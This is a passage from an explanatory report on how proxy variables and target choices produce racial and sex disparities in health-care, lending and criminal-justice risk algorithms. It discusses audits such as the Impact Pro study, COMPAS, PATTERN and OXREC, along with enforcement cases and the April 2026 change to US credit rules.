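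| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The other measures changed much less, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy could have defended any of the three targets. The argument for predicting avoidable cost is that care-management programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises. These programmes do not reduce overall costs, which weakens the argument for selecting patients by total cost.

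An overall accuracy check can reveal a model that works badly for everyone. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* mentions a widely used sepsis prediction model that performed poorly at its standard alert thresholds. But the cost algorithm would have passed such a check, and even a comparison by race that used cost as the outcome.

Doctors corrected only a little of the algorithm's bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, which is not significantly different, while choosing those with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have produced 26.9%.

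### What happened to the product

The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

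The paper does not name the product, but press reports identified it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* gives an estimate of 100 million Americans affected. The day after the study came out, New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports that the letter called the results unlawful whether or not they were intended.

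Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database. The company said that the cost model was only one of many pieces of information for choosing patients, and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. At the hospital in the study, the enrolment figures are evidence against this defence, because doctors' choices barely changed the racial mix of enrolled patients.

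The 84% improvement came from an experiment on the manufacturer's data, so it does not show that hospitals ever received a corrected version. In its letter, New York opened an investigation but did not find that the company had broken the law.

Predicted spending also determines what the US government pays private insurers under Medicare Advantage, which covers more than half of people in Medicare. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* explains that the formula predicts a person's spending from demographic characteristics and diagnoses, based on past claims. Cost is a more sensible target here because the insurer pays the bills. But if a group received too little care in the past, a formula based on past spending will tend to allow too little money for its future care.

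Newer clinical studies have measured errors by group in far more models. However, the chest X-ray experiments described earlier used archived images and, in most cases, models the researchers had trained themselves. Unlike the hospital audit, they could not measure how doctors would respond to a model's output.

### Comparing similar mortgage applicants

Studies of lending have usually compared approval rates or interest rates between groups. A gap may reflect real differences in borrowers' ability to repay, so researchers try to compare applicants with similar finances. In the 1990s, Alicia Munnell and colleagues found large racial gaps in mortgage approval in Boston, which shrank but did not disappear when they accounted for creditworthiness. Other researchers disputed the result for years, partly because adding more variables could change it.

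Since 2018, US mortgage lenders have had to report more about applicants' finances, including credit scores, debts relative to income and loan size relative to home value. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, used these records for nearly all US applications from 2018 and 2019. They found large racial and ethnic gaps in approval and pricing, which were smaller but still substantial among applicants with similar finances.

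Lewis-Faupel and Tenev also found that a factor missing from the data, if as closely linked to race and to lenders' decisions as the credit score, could explain part of the remaining gaps in pricing but not those in approval. They do not claim that discrimination caused the rest. Incomplete paperwork, differences in how many lenders people approach, and other unrecorded circumstances could contribute.

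In a 2022 study, Robert Bartlett and colleagues examined US mortgages with government-backed guarantees. The lender bears almost no risk of loss from default on these loans, so a borrower's risk gives it little reason to charge more. Minority borrowers nevertheless paid higher interest rates.

Critics replied that interest rates are only part of the price. A borrower can pay an upfront fee, called discount points, to get a lower rate. If White borrowers do this more often, they will have lower rates on average even if lenders offer everyone the same terms. According to Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo argue that this may explain the apparent gaps in one large government-insured programme. But David Hao Zhang and Paul Willen found that the gaps came at least partly from the combinations of fees and rates that lenders offered.

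These studies mix decisions by loan officers with decisions by software. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo studied applications that had gone through automated underwriting systems. Lenders rejected applicants from some minority groups 1 to 2 percentage points more often than the applicants' recorded finances would predict. The researchers think incomplete applications and other unrecorded factors may explain the difference.

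Andreas Fuster and colleagues found in *Predictably Unequal?* (2022) that Black and Hispanic borrowers would be less likely than others to benefit if mortgage lenders replaced traditional statistical models with machine learning. They attributed this mainly to the new models' greater flexibility in relating permitted inputs to default, and less to the models' ability to infer a borrower's race.

Coots and colleagues point out that comparing applicants with similar finances has a basic weakness as a test of an algorithm that doesn't use race as an input. Two applicants with identical inputs get identical terms, so researchers who adjust for every input will find no effect of race, even if the algorithm greatly overestimates one group's risk. If researchers lack some of the inputs, they may find a gap, but it could be larger or smaller than any real discrimination.

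### Why default rates mislead and profits help

The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing profits rather than default rates, because default rates can differ between groups even when a lender holds everyone to the same standard.

Suppose that groups A and B each take out 100 one-year loans of $1,000, and that borrowers who default repay nothing. The table shows group A at one interest rate and group B at two possible rates.

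| | Group A | Group B, priced accurately | Group B, overcharged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interest rate | 20% | 13.7% | 20% |
| Borrowers who default | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Total repaid | $108,000 | $108,015 | $114,000 |
| Lender's return | 8% | 8% | 14% |

Group A defaults twice as often as group B in both cases, so overcharging shows up in the lender's returns but not in the default rates. If the lender charges group B 13.7%, the rate matches the group's risk and the lender earns the same return from both groups. If it charges 20%, it earns much more from group B because the rate is too high for the risk.

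The test assumes the lender wants the same expected return from every borrower, which a competitive market should encourage. A lender that dislikes risk may want a higher return from riskier borrowers, so an auditor has to check whether this could explain a gap in returns.

### An audit with the lender's own inputs

Coots and colleagues applied the test to a large US online platform that approves and prices unsecured personal loans without human involvement. Their data covered 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and included the monthly repayments and every input to the platform's risk model. The platform did not record race or sex, so it estimated race with BISG and sex from first names.

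The researchers pooled each group's loans and calculated the internal rate of return, the annual interest rate at which the repayments are worth exactly what the lender paid out:

| Group | Default rate | Average annual percentage rate | Lender's return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
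| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |

Hispanic borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers but also paid more interest, so the lender earned similar returns from both groups. Black borrowers defaulted more often than Hispanic borrowers but did not pay more interest. Women paid almost the same interest rates as men even though they defaulted less often.

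The platform undercharged Black borrowers and overcharged women relative to their risk. Loans to men also earned less than loans to women within each racial group. The assumption that hidden proxies always harm Black people and women would therefore have been wrong about Black borrowers.

### Where the difference came from

Risk aversion does not explain the lower returns on loans to Black borrowers and men. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and both groups were among those with the highest target returns. The lender also lost a larger share of the money it lent them. Risk aversion should therefore have made their loans slightly more profitable.

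Another possibility is that Black borrowers and men were better at finding bargains and accepted only the platform's most favourable offers. To test this, Coots and colleagues used a second dataset of 125,345 loan applications from 2021 to 2023. They estimated what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the first loan they requested. The gaps looked much the same. This estimate is less direct than the main result because it relies on predicted returns for loans many applicants never took.

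The remaining possible cause was the platform's risk model. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers built a substitute from the same inputs, without race or sex. The substitute was well calibrated for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men. It clearly underestimated risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women.

The researchers could not be sure that the platform's own model made the same errors, so they checked the interest rates the platform had charged. The platform charges more when it expects more risk, so borrowers with the same rate should be about equally risky if its estimates are right. But at any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men. A regulator could repeat this check without seeing the model if it could estimate borrowers' race and sex.

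The blind-prediction formula implies these errors when people with the same file differ in risk by group and the inputs only partly reveal the group. Here the model harmed women because it had too little information about them.

The audit doesn't explain why borrowers with the same credit file differ in risk. Coots and colleagues mention, as only one of many possible explanations, that some groups may have less access to help from family and friends in a crisis, which the file would not record.

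### How far the result extends

The audit covers loan prices but not approvals. If a lender turned away some Black applicants at random and charged the rest fair prices, the discrimination would not appear in its returns. The audit also covers only one lender, whose three-year loans ran through the pandemic. Some differences in repayment may therefore reflect who lost income in 2020, which no model could have predicted from applications made in 2019.

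The inferred demographics add further uncertainty. The platform could not estimate race for 14.6% of borrowers or sex for 17%. Results were similar when the researchers assigned each person to their most likely group instead of using probabilities, but both methods rely on the same estimates. Coots and colleagues note that using inferred race may understate disparities.

Studies of credit scores have also found errors that differ by race and sex. Coots and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which consumer credit scores underestimated Black borrowers' risk, and another from that year in which scores overestimated the risk of women with poor credit. An older study found that business credit scores underestimated the risk that minority business owners would pay late. Lenders that rely on such scores may make similar errors.

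Some mortgage evidence shows the opposite error. In a 2012 study that Lewis-Faupel and Tenev describe, James Kau and colleagues found that borrowers in mostly Black neighbourhoods paid higher rates than the performance of their loans justified. However, the study grouped people by neighbourhood and covered conventional fixed-rate mortgages. The direction of the error probably depends on the product, the lender and the period, so an auditor can't infer it from another lender's results.

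### What adding race and sex would do

Coots and colleagues also trained a version of their risk model that received the estimated probabilities of race and sex. It was well calibrated for every group. Its AUROC was 0.667, compared with 0.665 for the blind model, so overall accuracy alone would have given almost no reason to include the estimates. The researchers used the same estimates to define the groups, so the result does not guarantee that the model would be calibrated for people's actual race.

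Using this model would raise approval rates by about 1.5 percentage points for women and 1 point for White, Hispanic and Asian applicants. It would lower them by about 3 points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, and stay about the same for the other groups. On a three-year loan of $8,000, a 0.8-point increase adds about $120 in interest.

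Losing access to a loan may matter more than paying a higher price for one, but it does not always leave the borrower worse off. A borrower whom the blind model wrongly rates as safe may default and end up with a damaged credit record as well as the debt. The audit did not follow borrowers' finances, so it does not show whether the cheaper loans left Black borrowers better off.

US law does not allow lenders to use race or sex in this way, because that would be disparate treatment. Coots and colleagues argue that the blind model's unequal pricing could itself be disparate impact, but they wrote before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's April 2026 rule removed disparate impact from its credit regulation. Lenders could avoid the conflict if they found permitted inputs that explain the remaining difference in risk, but nobody knows what those inputs are or whether lenders could collect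 them.

The disagreement is partly about what fairness requires. The model that ignores race and sex charges the average woman too much for her risk. The model that uses them matches each group's prices to its average risk, but it charges a Black borrower who would have repaid in full more than a White borrower with an identical file.

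## Risk scores used by courts and probation services

Courts, prisons and probation services use scores that estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime or, before a trial, to miss a court date. Most scores are weighted sums of a dozen or so facts about the person. A judge may consult one when deciding whether to release a defendant on bail. At sentencing, the score usually reaches the judge in a probation officer's report. It can later affect how closely officers supervise someone or when a prisoner is released.

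Risk scores do not normally use race, but they almost always use age and criminal record, and some also use employment, income or neighbourhood, all of which can correlate with race.

### Arrest in place of crime

No court can observe every crime that a released person commits, so developers usually train and test their scores on rearrest. Rearrest is a proxy target for reoffending, just as the cost of care is for illness. It misses crimes that police never solve and includes arrests of innocent people. It also depends on where police patrol and whom they stop. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac found that police in Oakland, California, made drug arrests mostly in poorer, non-white neighbourhoods, although survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread across the city.

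Unequal policing can distort a risk score's inputs (prior arrests) and its target (rearrest) in the same direction, and the usual tests then miss the distortion. Suppose two men have each committed four crimes and each have a 40% chance of committing one more. Police make an arrest for 75% of crimes in the first man's neighbourhood and 50% in the second's, so on average the first will have three prior arrests and the second two. A tool that adds 10 percentage points of risk per prior arrest gives them scores of 30% and 20%. These scores exactly match each man's chance of rearrest (0.4 × 75% and 0.4 × 50%), even though the men are equally likely to reoffend.

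If police later made arrests for 50% of crimes in both neighbourhoods, each man's chance of rearrest would be 20%. The first man's record would still show three arrests, so the tool would now overestimate even his chance of rearrest, the outcome it is meant to predict.

Arrests for violent crimes probably reflect offending more closely than drug arrests do, because victims report many violent crimes and police have less choice about whether to act.

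### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known score is COMPAS, developed by the US company Northpointe (now Equivant). It rates defendants from 1 to 10 using their criminal records and a long questionnaire. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, in which Julia Angwin and colleagues compared the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of rearrest.

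| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rearrest rate | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False-negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rearrest rate among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the two middle rows. Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a high score. Northpointe's reply that July, by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, emphasised the last row. A high score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups, so it would not mislead a judge who didn't know the defendant's race. Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp reached a similar conclusion in a separate reply that year.

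In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the economist Matias Barenstein showed that ProPublica had made a mistake in preparing its data. The journalists correctly dropped people without a new arrest whom they could not follow for two full years, but they kept people with a new arrest who should have been dropped for the same reason. This raised the apparent two-year rearrest rate from about 36% to 45%. It also inflated the share of flagged people who had a new arrest, the figure Northpointe's defence relied on.

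ProPublica mistakenly included too many people with a new arrest, but this barely affected its main finding. The journalists had correctly selected the people without a new arrest, so the mistake did not change the false-positive rates. It also does not change the false-negative rate much if the extra people had similar scores to the others with a new arrest.

### Why both sides could be right

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained the conflict in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let p be a group's rearrest rate and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged people whom police rearrest. FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. For any group and any tool,

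FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting. Out of N people, police rearrest pN, and the tool has flagged (1 − FNR)pN of these. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying (1 − FNR)pN by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who are not rearrested gives the false-positive rate.

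Now apply a tool with a PPV of 60% and a false-negative rate of 35% to two groups of 600 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rearrest rate | 50% | 40% |
| People with a new arrest | 300 | 240 |
| Correctly flagged (65% of these) | 195 | 156 |
| Wrongly flagged | 130 | 104 |
| People without a new arrest | 300 | 360 |
| False-positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The tool is equally reliable for both groups in Northpointe's sense but still fails ProPublica's test. Group A has more people for the tool to flag correctly, so at equal reliability it also has more false positives. It also has fewer people without a new arrest, which raises its false positive rate further. Putting the Broward County figures into the identity gives false positive rates of about 44% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, close to what ProPublica measured.

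Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a more general result, covering scores as well as yes-or-no flags, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Their three conditions were calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who reoffend, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at equal rates.

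If a risk score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its reoffending rate p. If the average is x for people who reoffend and y for those who don't, then px + (1 − p)y = p. If two groups have the same x and y but different p, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

A court could equalise the false-positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for one group, but it would then treat people with the same score differently because of their race. Better data might also reduce the conflict. The p in the identity is the rate of rearrest, and the example of the two men with four crimes each shows that groups that offend equally often can have different rearrest rates. In that case, part of the conflict comes from using arrest as the target. The Broward County data cannot show how large that part is, because they contain no measure of crime other than arrests.

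### PATTERN in US federal prisons

The most detailed official figures are for PATTERN, which the US Federal Bureau of Prisons has used since 2020. It adds up points for as many as 15 items, which do not include race, neighbourhood or income. On the men's scale for any kind of reoffending, the longest criminal record adds 40 points and being under 26 adds 35, while completing prison courses can subtract 12. A second scale predicts violent reoffending, and both scales have separate versions for women.

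The result affects how long people stay in prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days in which they meet the bureau's conditions, or 15 days if their risk stays minimum or low over two consecutive assessments. The credits count towards earlier supervised release, home confinement or a place in a halfway house. Prisoners at medium or high risk must also petition the warden before they can use any credits, according to *Federal Prisons* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office for Congress.

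After public comment on the first version of PATTERN, its developers removed two items that they believed worsened racial disparities, according to the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency. An NPR investigation then found that mathematical and other errors had put thousands of prisoners in the wrong risk category (Connecticut Public, 2022). The department introduced a corrected version that spring but said it would neither worsen nor solve the racial bias.

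The latest revalidation that GAO lists is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). Its researchers scored 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019 and checked who returned to federal prison or had a new arrest within three years. These are the results for men on the general scale, with medium and high scores counted as flags:

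| Men | Rearrest or return | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | PPV | Risk compared with white men at the same score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 43% | 19% | 37% | 72% | – |
| Black | 50% | 41% | 23% | 66% | −6.6 points |
| Hispanic | 42% | 23% | 39% | 66% | −4.3 points |
| Asian | 28% | 12% | 37% | 67% | −9.3 points |
| Native American | 72% | 41% | 25% | 83% | +12.5 points |

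The scale fails the calibration test in the last column. By the researchers' measure of reoffending, Black men were less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, so the scale overestimated their risk relative to white men's. Northpointe's defence of COMPAS therefore does not apply to PATTERN. But Black men's higher rearrest rate also contributes to the gap in false-positive rates. If flagged Black men had reoffended as often as flagged white men (72%), and their false-negative rate had stayed the same, their false-positive rate would be about 30% by the identity, still well above the white rate of 19%.

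The scale instead underestimated risk for Native American men. More than half of those with minimum or low scores were arrested again or returned to prison.

False-positive rates can be misleading about calibration, as the scale for violent reoffending shows. Its false-positive rate was 47% for Black men and 29% for white men, a gap similar to that on the general scale. Yet at the same score, Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men to have a new arrest for violence, so this scale underestimated their relative risk. An auditor who compared only false-positive rates would think that both scales overestimated it.

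Black women reoffended less often than white women (27% versus 34%), but the general scale wrongly flagged slightly more of them (13% versus 11%), so higher rearrest rates cannot explain the disparity among women. At the same score, Black women were 7.9 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white women, up from 6.9 points in the previous year's group. The overestimate of Black men's risk also grew.

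The scales also make different mistakes for men and women. The general scale wrongly flagged 11% of women who did not reoffend and missed 64% of those who did, compared with 29% and 30% for men, mainly because it flagged far fewer women. The labels correspond to roughly the same reoffending rates for both sexes. Among people with a low score, 34% of women and 31% of men reoffended.

The researchers suggest that changes in arrest rates over time may have contributed to the racial differences. These changes cannot fully explain the differences for Black women, because the tool already overestimated their risk in the data that developers used to build and first test it. The National Institute of Justice calls the problem its leading concern and hopes to replace rearrest with reconviction as the outcome the tool predicts. In January 2026, GAO reported that it was still too soon to know whether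 researchers could collect the reconviction data. Using reconviction would exclude many arrests of innocent people but would still miss crimes that never led to an arrest.

### OXREC in Dutch probation

Probation officers in the Netherlands must use a tool called OXREC whenever they advise a court or prosecutor about a suspect or offender. The tool, developed at Oxford University, uses 13 characteristics, including age, sex, drug use, income and a score for the person's neighbourhood, to estimate the chance of reoffending within two years. The Dutch justice inspectorate examined OXREC in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026).

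The inspectors found that the software had never worked as intended since its introduction in 2018. Programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people who had not been in prison, which made risk estimates too low for prisoners and too high for the others. They had also entered the wrong weight for drug problems, and the services applied the tool as if nobody had a severe mental illness.

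In simulations covering the possible inputs, these and related faults changed the risk category for general reoffending in about 21% of cases. The category was too low in 14.4% and too high in 6.7%. The inspectors did not check how often this happened to real people, and the simulated cases may not be representative of them. They also did not break the errors down by ethnicity, so the errors are not evidence of ethnic bias.

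The inspectors were separately concerned about discrimination. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality, and allows their use only under strict conditions. The law professor Gijs van Dijck warned about the neighbourhood score in 2020. The probation services answered that OXREC did not include a question about ethnicity, and the responsible minister said that the score reflected social and economic status. The inspectors point out that neither the services nor the minister explained why the neighbourhood score would not be a proxy.

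The services also said that the neighbourhood score changes the estimate by only 0 to 2% on average. This weakens their case for keeping it, because one condition for using a proxy is that it substantially improves the tool. The services never tested OXREC without neighbourhood and income. The inspectors conclude that the current use of these inputs is unlawful, but they did not measure whether OXREC overestimates the risk of people with a migration background.

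The original tool used migration background as an input. To avoid treating people differently by ethnicity, the Dutch version gives everyone 30.75% of that input's weight, because that share of the Swedish prisoners in the training data had a migration background. The inspectors object that the proper way to remove an input is to retrain the model without it.

Their remedy could make the proxy problem worse. If developers retrained the model without migration background, the weights for neighbourhood and income could absorb its predictive effect, as in the blind lending model. Giving everyone the same share resembles the fixed weights that insurance mathematicians propose, but it does not stop people in poor neighbourhoods with many migrants from getting higher scores, which was van Dijck's objection.

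There are better reasons to retrain OXREC. Its weights come from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, while the Dutch services also use it to score people who have not been convicted. Its AUROC was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in a Dutch test.

Officers may depart from the score if they give reasons, but a training podcast told them their own judgement was no more reliable than tossing a coin. In 2023 and 2024, the services used OXREC about 43,500 times a year, and officers' final ratings matched it in 78% of cases. The 78% figure does not show how often the score changed an officer's mind, because many would have reached the same rating without it. Some of the five officers the inspectors interviewed said the score could be decisive when they were in doubt.

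### What judges do with the scores

The harm a risk score does at a hearing depends on how judges use it. A biased score does no harm if the judge ignores it, but judges can widen disparities even with a well-calibrated score by following it more readily for one group. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing but not to let it determine the sentence. It is usually hard to tell whether a judge has followed such a rule.

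ProPublica reported an earlier Wisconsin case in which a judge who had seen Paul Zilly's high COMPAS score sentenced him to two years in prison for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. At a later hearing, one of the tool's creators testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge cut the prison term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without seeing the score. The case is unusually clear evidence that a score affected a sentence, but it does not show a racial effect.

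Larger studies have also found that risk scores affect sentences. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, examined what happened when Virginia introduced risk scores for felony sentencing. Defendants with higher scores got longer sentences than before, and those with lower scores got shorter ones. Judges often departed from the scores to be lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk because of their age.

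The best evidence on race concerns bail in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with more white residents also changed their decisions more in response to the law, so white defendants gained more from it. Stevenson found the same regional pattern in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), but after allowing for it, she found no effect on racial disparities in detention. The two results are compatible if the overrides affected bail terms more than they affected who eventually stayed in jail.

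A randomised trial avoids the problem of regional trends. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues showed a judge pretrial risk scores in a random selection of cases. The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, and the researchers detected no effect on existing racial differences. A trial in one county cannot rule out effects elsewhere, particularly where the law sets what judges must do with a given score.

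Scores can also affect rich and poor defendants differently. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave 340 judges a written case in which the defendant was either relatively poor or relatively affluent. Adding the same risk information made judges more likely to choose prison for the poor defendant and less likely to for the affluent one. The cases were hypothetical, so the result is evidence about how judges reason, but the study did not measure real sentences.

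The racial effects of the two government tools are still inferred rather than measured. The Dutch inspectors found OXREC's estimates mentioned in 97 published court rulings, but they did not examine whether the scores had changed the advice or the sentences, or measure any effect on how strictly officers supervised people of different backgrounds. Under US federal prison rules, an eligible prisoner with a higher risk rating earns credits at a lower rate, which amounts to about 60 fewer days of credits a year. But the revalidation covers people who left prison before PATTERN came into use, so its error rates cannot show how much longer Black prisoners have stayed in prison because the tool overestimated their risk.

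## Enforcement records and the law on proxies

An attorney general or a bank regulator can demand material that researchers almost never see, such as a lender's list of model inputs and its staff's chat messages. These files are often the best record of how a proxy entered real decisions, but they are one-sided. Many investigations end in a settlement, in which the enforcer sets out its allegations, the company denies them and no court decides who was right.

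### Earnest: a proxy that people chose

Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest in July 2025. According to the state Attorney General's Office, the company's refinancing model was a scorecard, in which people chose the variables and weights they expected to predict default. Each variable contributed a subscore, and a higher total earned the applicant a better rate. Until 13 September 2017, one variable was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college.

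The office alleges that this subscore penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, in both approvals and loan terms. It gives no figures for how many people were affected or what it cost them. Earnest denied breaking the law and settled without admitting that it had. The case is therefore good evidence that a lender used this proxy, but it reveals little about how much harm resulted.

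The college default rate was also not a learned shortcut, because it did not come from training. Anyone who read the list of variables could have spotted it, and lawyers already knew to check for it. The law firm Paul Hastings notes that federal agencies and private plaintiffs had long objected to lenders' use of these rates, until lenders changed their practices.

One of Earnest's later models may have been closer to a learned shortcut. Earnest began making new student loans in 2019, and the office alleges that the company designed the model for those loans at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. The model could then have used other inputs, such as a school's rank, as proxies for the deleted default rate, but the allegations do not establish that it did.

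People also made some of the decisions. Until 2018, underwriters could override the model, using a five-page list of factors with no instructions for weighing them. A job at a top law firm could get an applicant a discount. Staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages. An outsider with only the approval records could not have separated the model's effect from the underwriters'.

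The office alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Company policy required written confirmation that each new lending criterion complied with fair-lending rules, but the compliance officer never received any. Rejected applicants could not easily have found the problem either, because staff chose the reasons for a rejection from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu omitted educational variables. An applicant whose college had counted against them might therefore have received a different explanation.

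Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million. The attorney general may pass the money on to consumers but does not have to. Earnest must also test its models every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. For each application, it must keep the inputs, the model's prediction, the decision and the price, along with the repayment history of any loan it makes. An outcome audit, like the one of the online lending platform described earlier, requires these records.

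### Apple Card: an inquiry that found no violation

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained publicly that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the card's issuer, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In March 2021 it reported no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women. Spouses who share their finances can still have different credit histories, for example if one has mostly used the other's cards. The department criticised the bank for poor customer service and for explaining its decisions poorly.

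Unlike the Earnest settlement, this was a regulator's conclusion, based on the bank's own data. The regulator compared men and women with similar credit characteristics, which cannot reveal whether a blind model overstates women's risk. Checking that requires repayment records, and the card had launched only three months before the complaint. The inquiry is good evidence that the bank did not treat similar men and women differently, but it does not show whether the card's limits matched women's actual risk.

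### Upstart: when a lender must switch models

The lending platform Upstart also used data on applicants' education. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, submitted loan requests that differed only in the borrower's college. It reported that a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay about $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the method, but later that year it agreed with the group and the Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending model.

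The monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants significantly less often than White applicants. It then looked for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the lender's purpose about as well with a smaller gap in approval rates. Such alternatives often exist because many combinations of inputs and settings predict default almost equally well. The monitor found a possible alternative, but when the monitorship ended in 2024, the parties still disagreed about when Upstart would have to adopt such a model.

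An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants, with an AUROC of 0.750. An alternative approves 60% and 48%, with an AUROC of 0.747. If retraining either model on a fresh sample shifts its AUROC by 0.005, the alternative might do better next year, and the lender has little reason to refuse it. But if the best estimate is that the alternative adds $800,000 in losses on every $1 billion lent, the lender can object to that cost even though it is uncertain. In Upstart's case, the monitor compared an alternative's accuracy with the range of uncertainty around the existing model's. Upstart did not accept that an alternative within this range was as good as the existing model.

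Under the US credit guidance then in force, a practice with an unequal effect was lawful if it met a legitimate business need that less unequal means could not reasonably meet "as well". The guidance did not specify how much accuracy an alternative could lose and still meet the need "as well", and US credit rules never settled the question.

### What the April 2026 rule changed

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has since deleted that guidance. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April, ends the bureau's recognition of disparate-impact claims under the main federal law against discrimination in lending. The bureau also deleted a warning that people could challenge neutral factors in credit scoring systems because of their effects.

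The new guidance still prohibits using a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected characteristic if the lender "designed or applied" it with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging people on that basis. A lender that chose college default rates to exclude Black applicants would be liable for disparate treatment. The Massachusetts allegations against Earnest describe an unequal effect and a failure to test for it, rather than an intent to exclude.

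The table applies the old and new guidance to loans that only this law covers.

| What the lender does | Old guidance | New guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the model race as an input | Disparate treatment | Disparate treatment |
| Picks a proxy in order to exclude a group | Disparate treatment | Disparate treatment |
| Picks a proxy to predict default, unaware of its racial effect | Open to a disparate-impact claim | No liability |
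| Trains a model that infers race from many inputs | Open to a disparate-impact claim | No liability |
| Finds the effect in a test and keeps the model | Open to a disparate-impact claim | Depends on whether a court infers intent |

The fourth row describes the blind models in the earlier sections. Nobody designs the proxies these models use, and often nobody could name them. Disparate treatment does not apply because there is no intent for a court to find, but disparate impact would have applied.

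The last row is a harder case. In a 1979 case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent means acting because of an effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. By that standard, a lender that keeps a profitable model despite knowing its racial effect is probably safe. A lender that also rejects an equally accurate and fairer alternative would have more trouble explaining why. This gives a cautious lender a reason not to look for alternatives, although Congress added incentives for self-testing to the law in 1996.

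The evidence a regulator needs also changes. Under the old guidance, it could begin with approval rates, but to prove intent it needs evidence of what people at the company were thinking, such as the internal messages in the Earnest investigation. Industry groups asked the bureau to confirm that statistical gaps alone cannot prove disparate treatment, but the bureau left that question to the courts. It also declined to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance.

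### The argument over the statute

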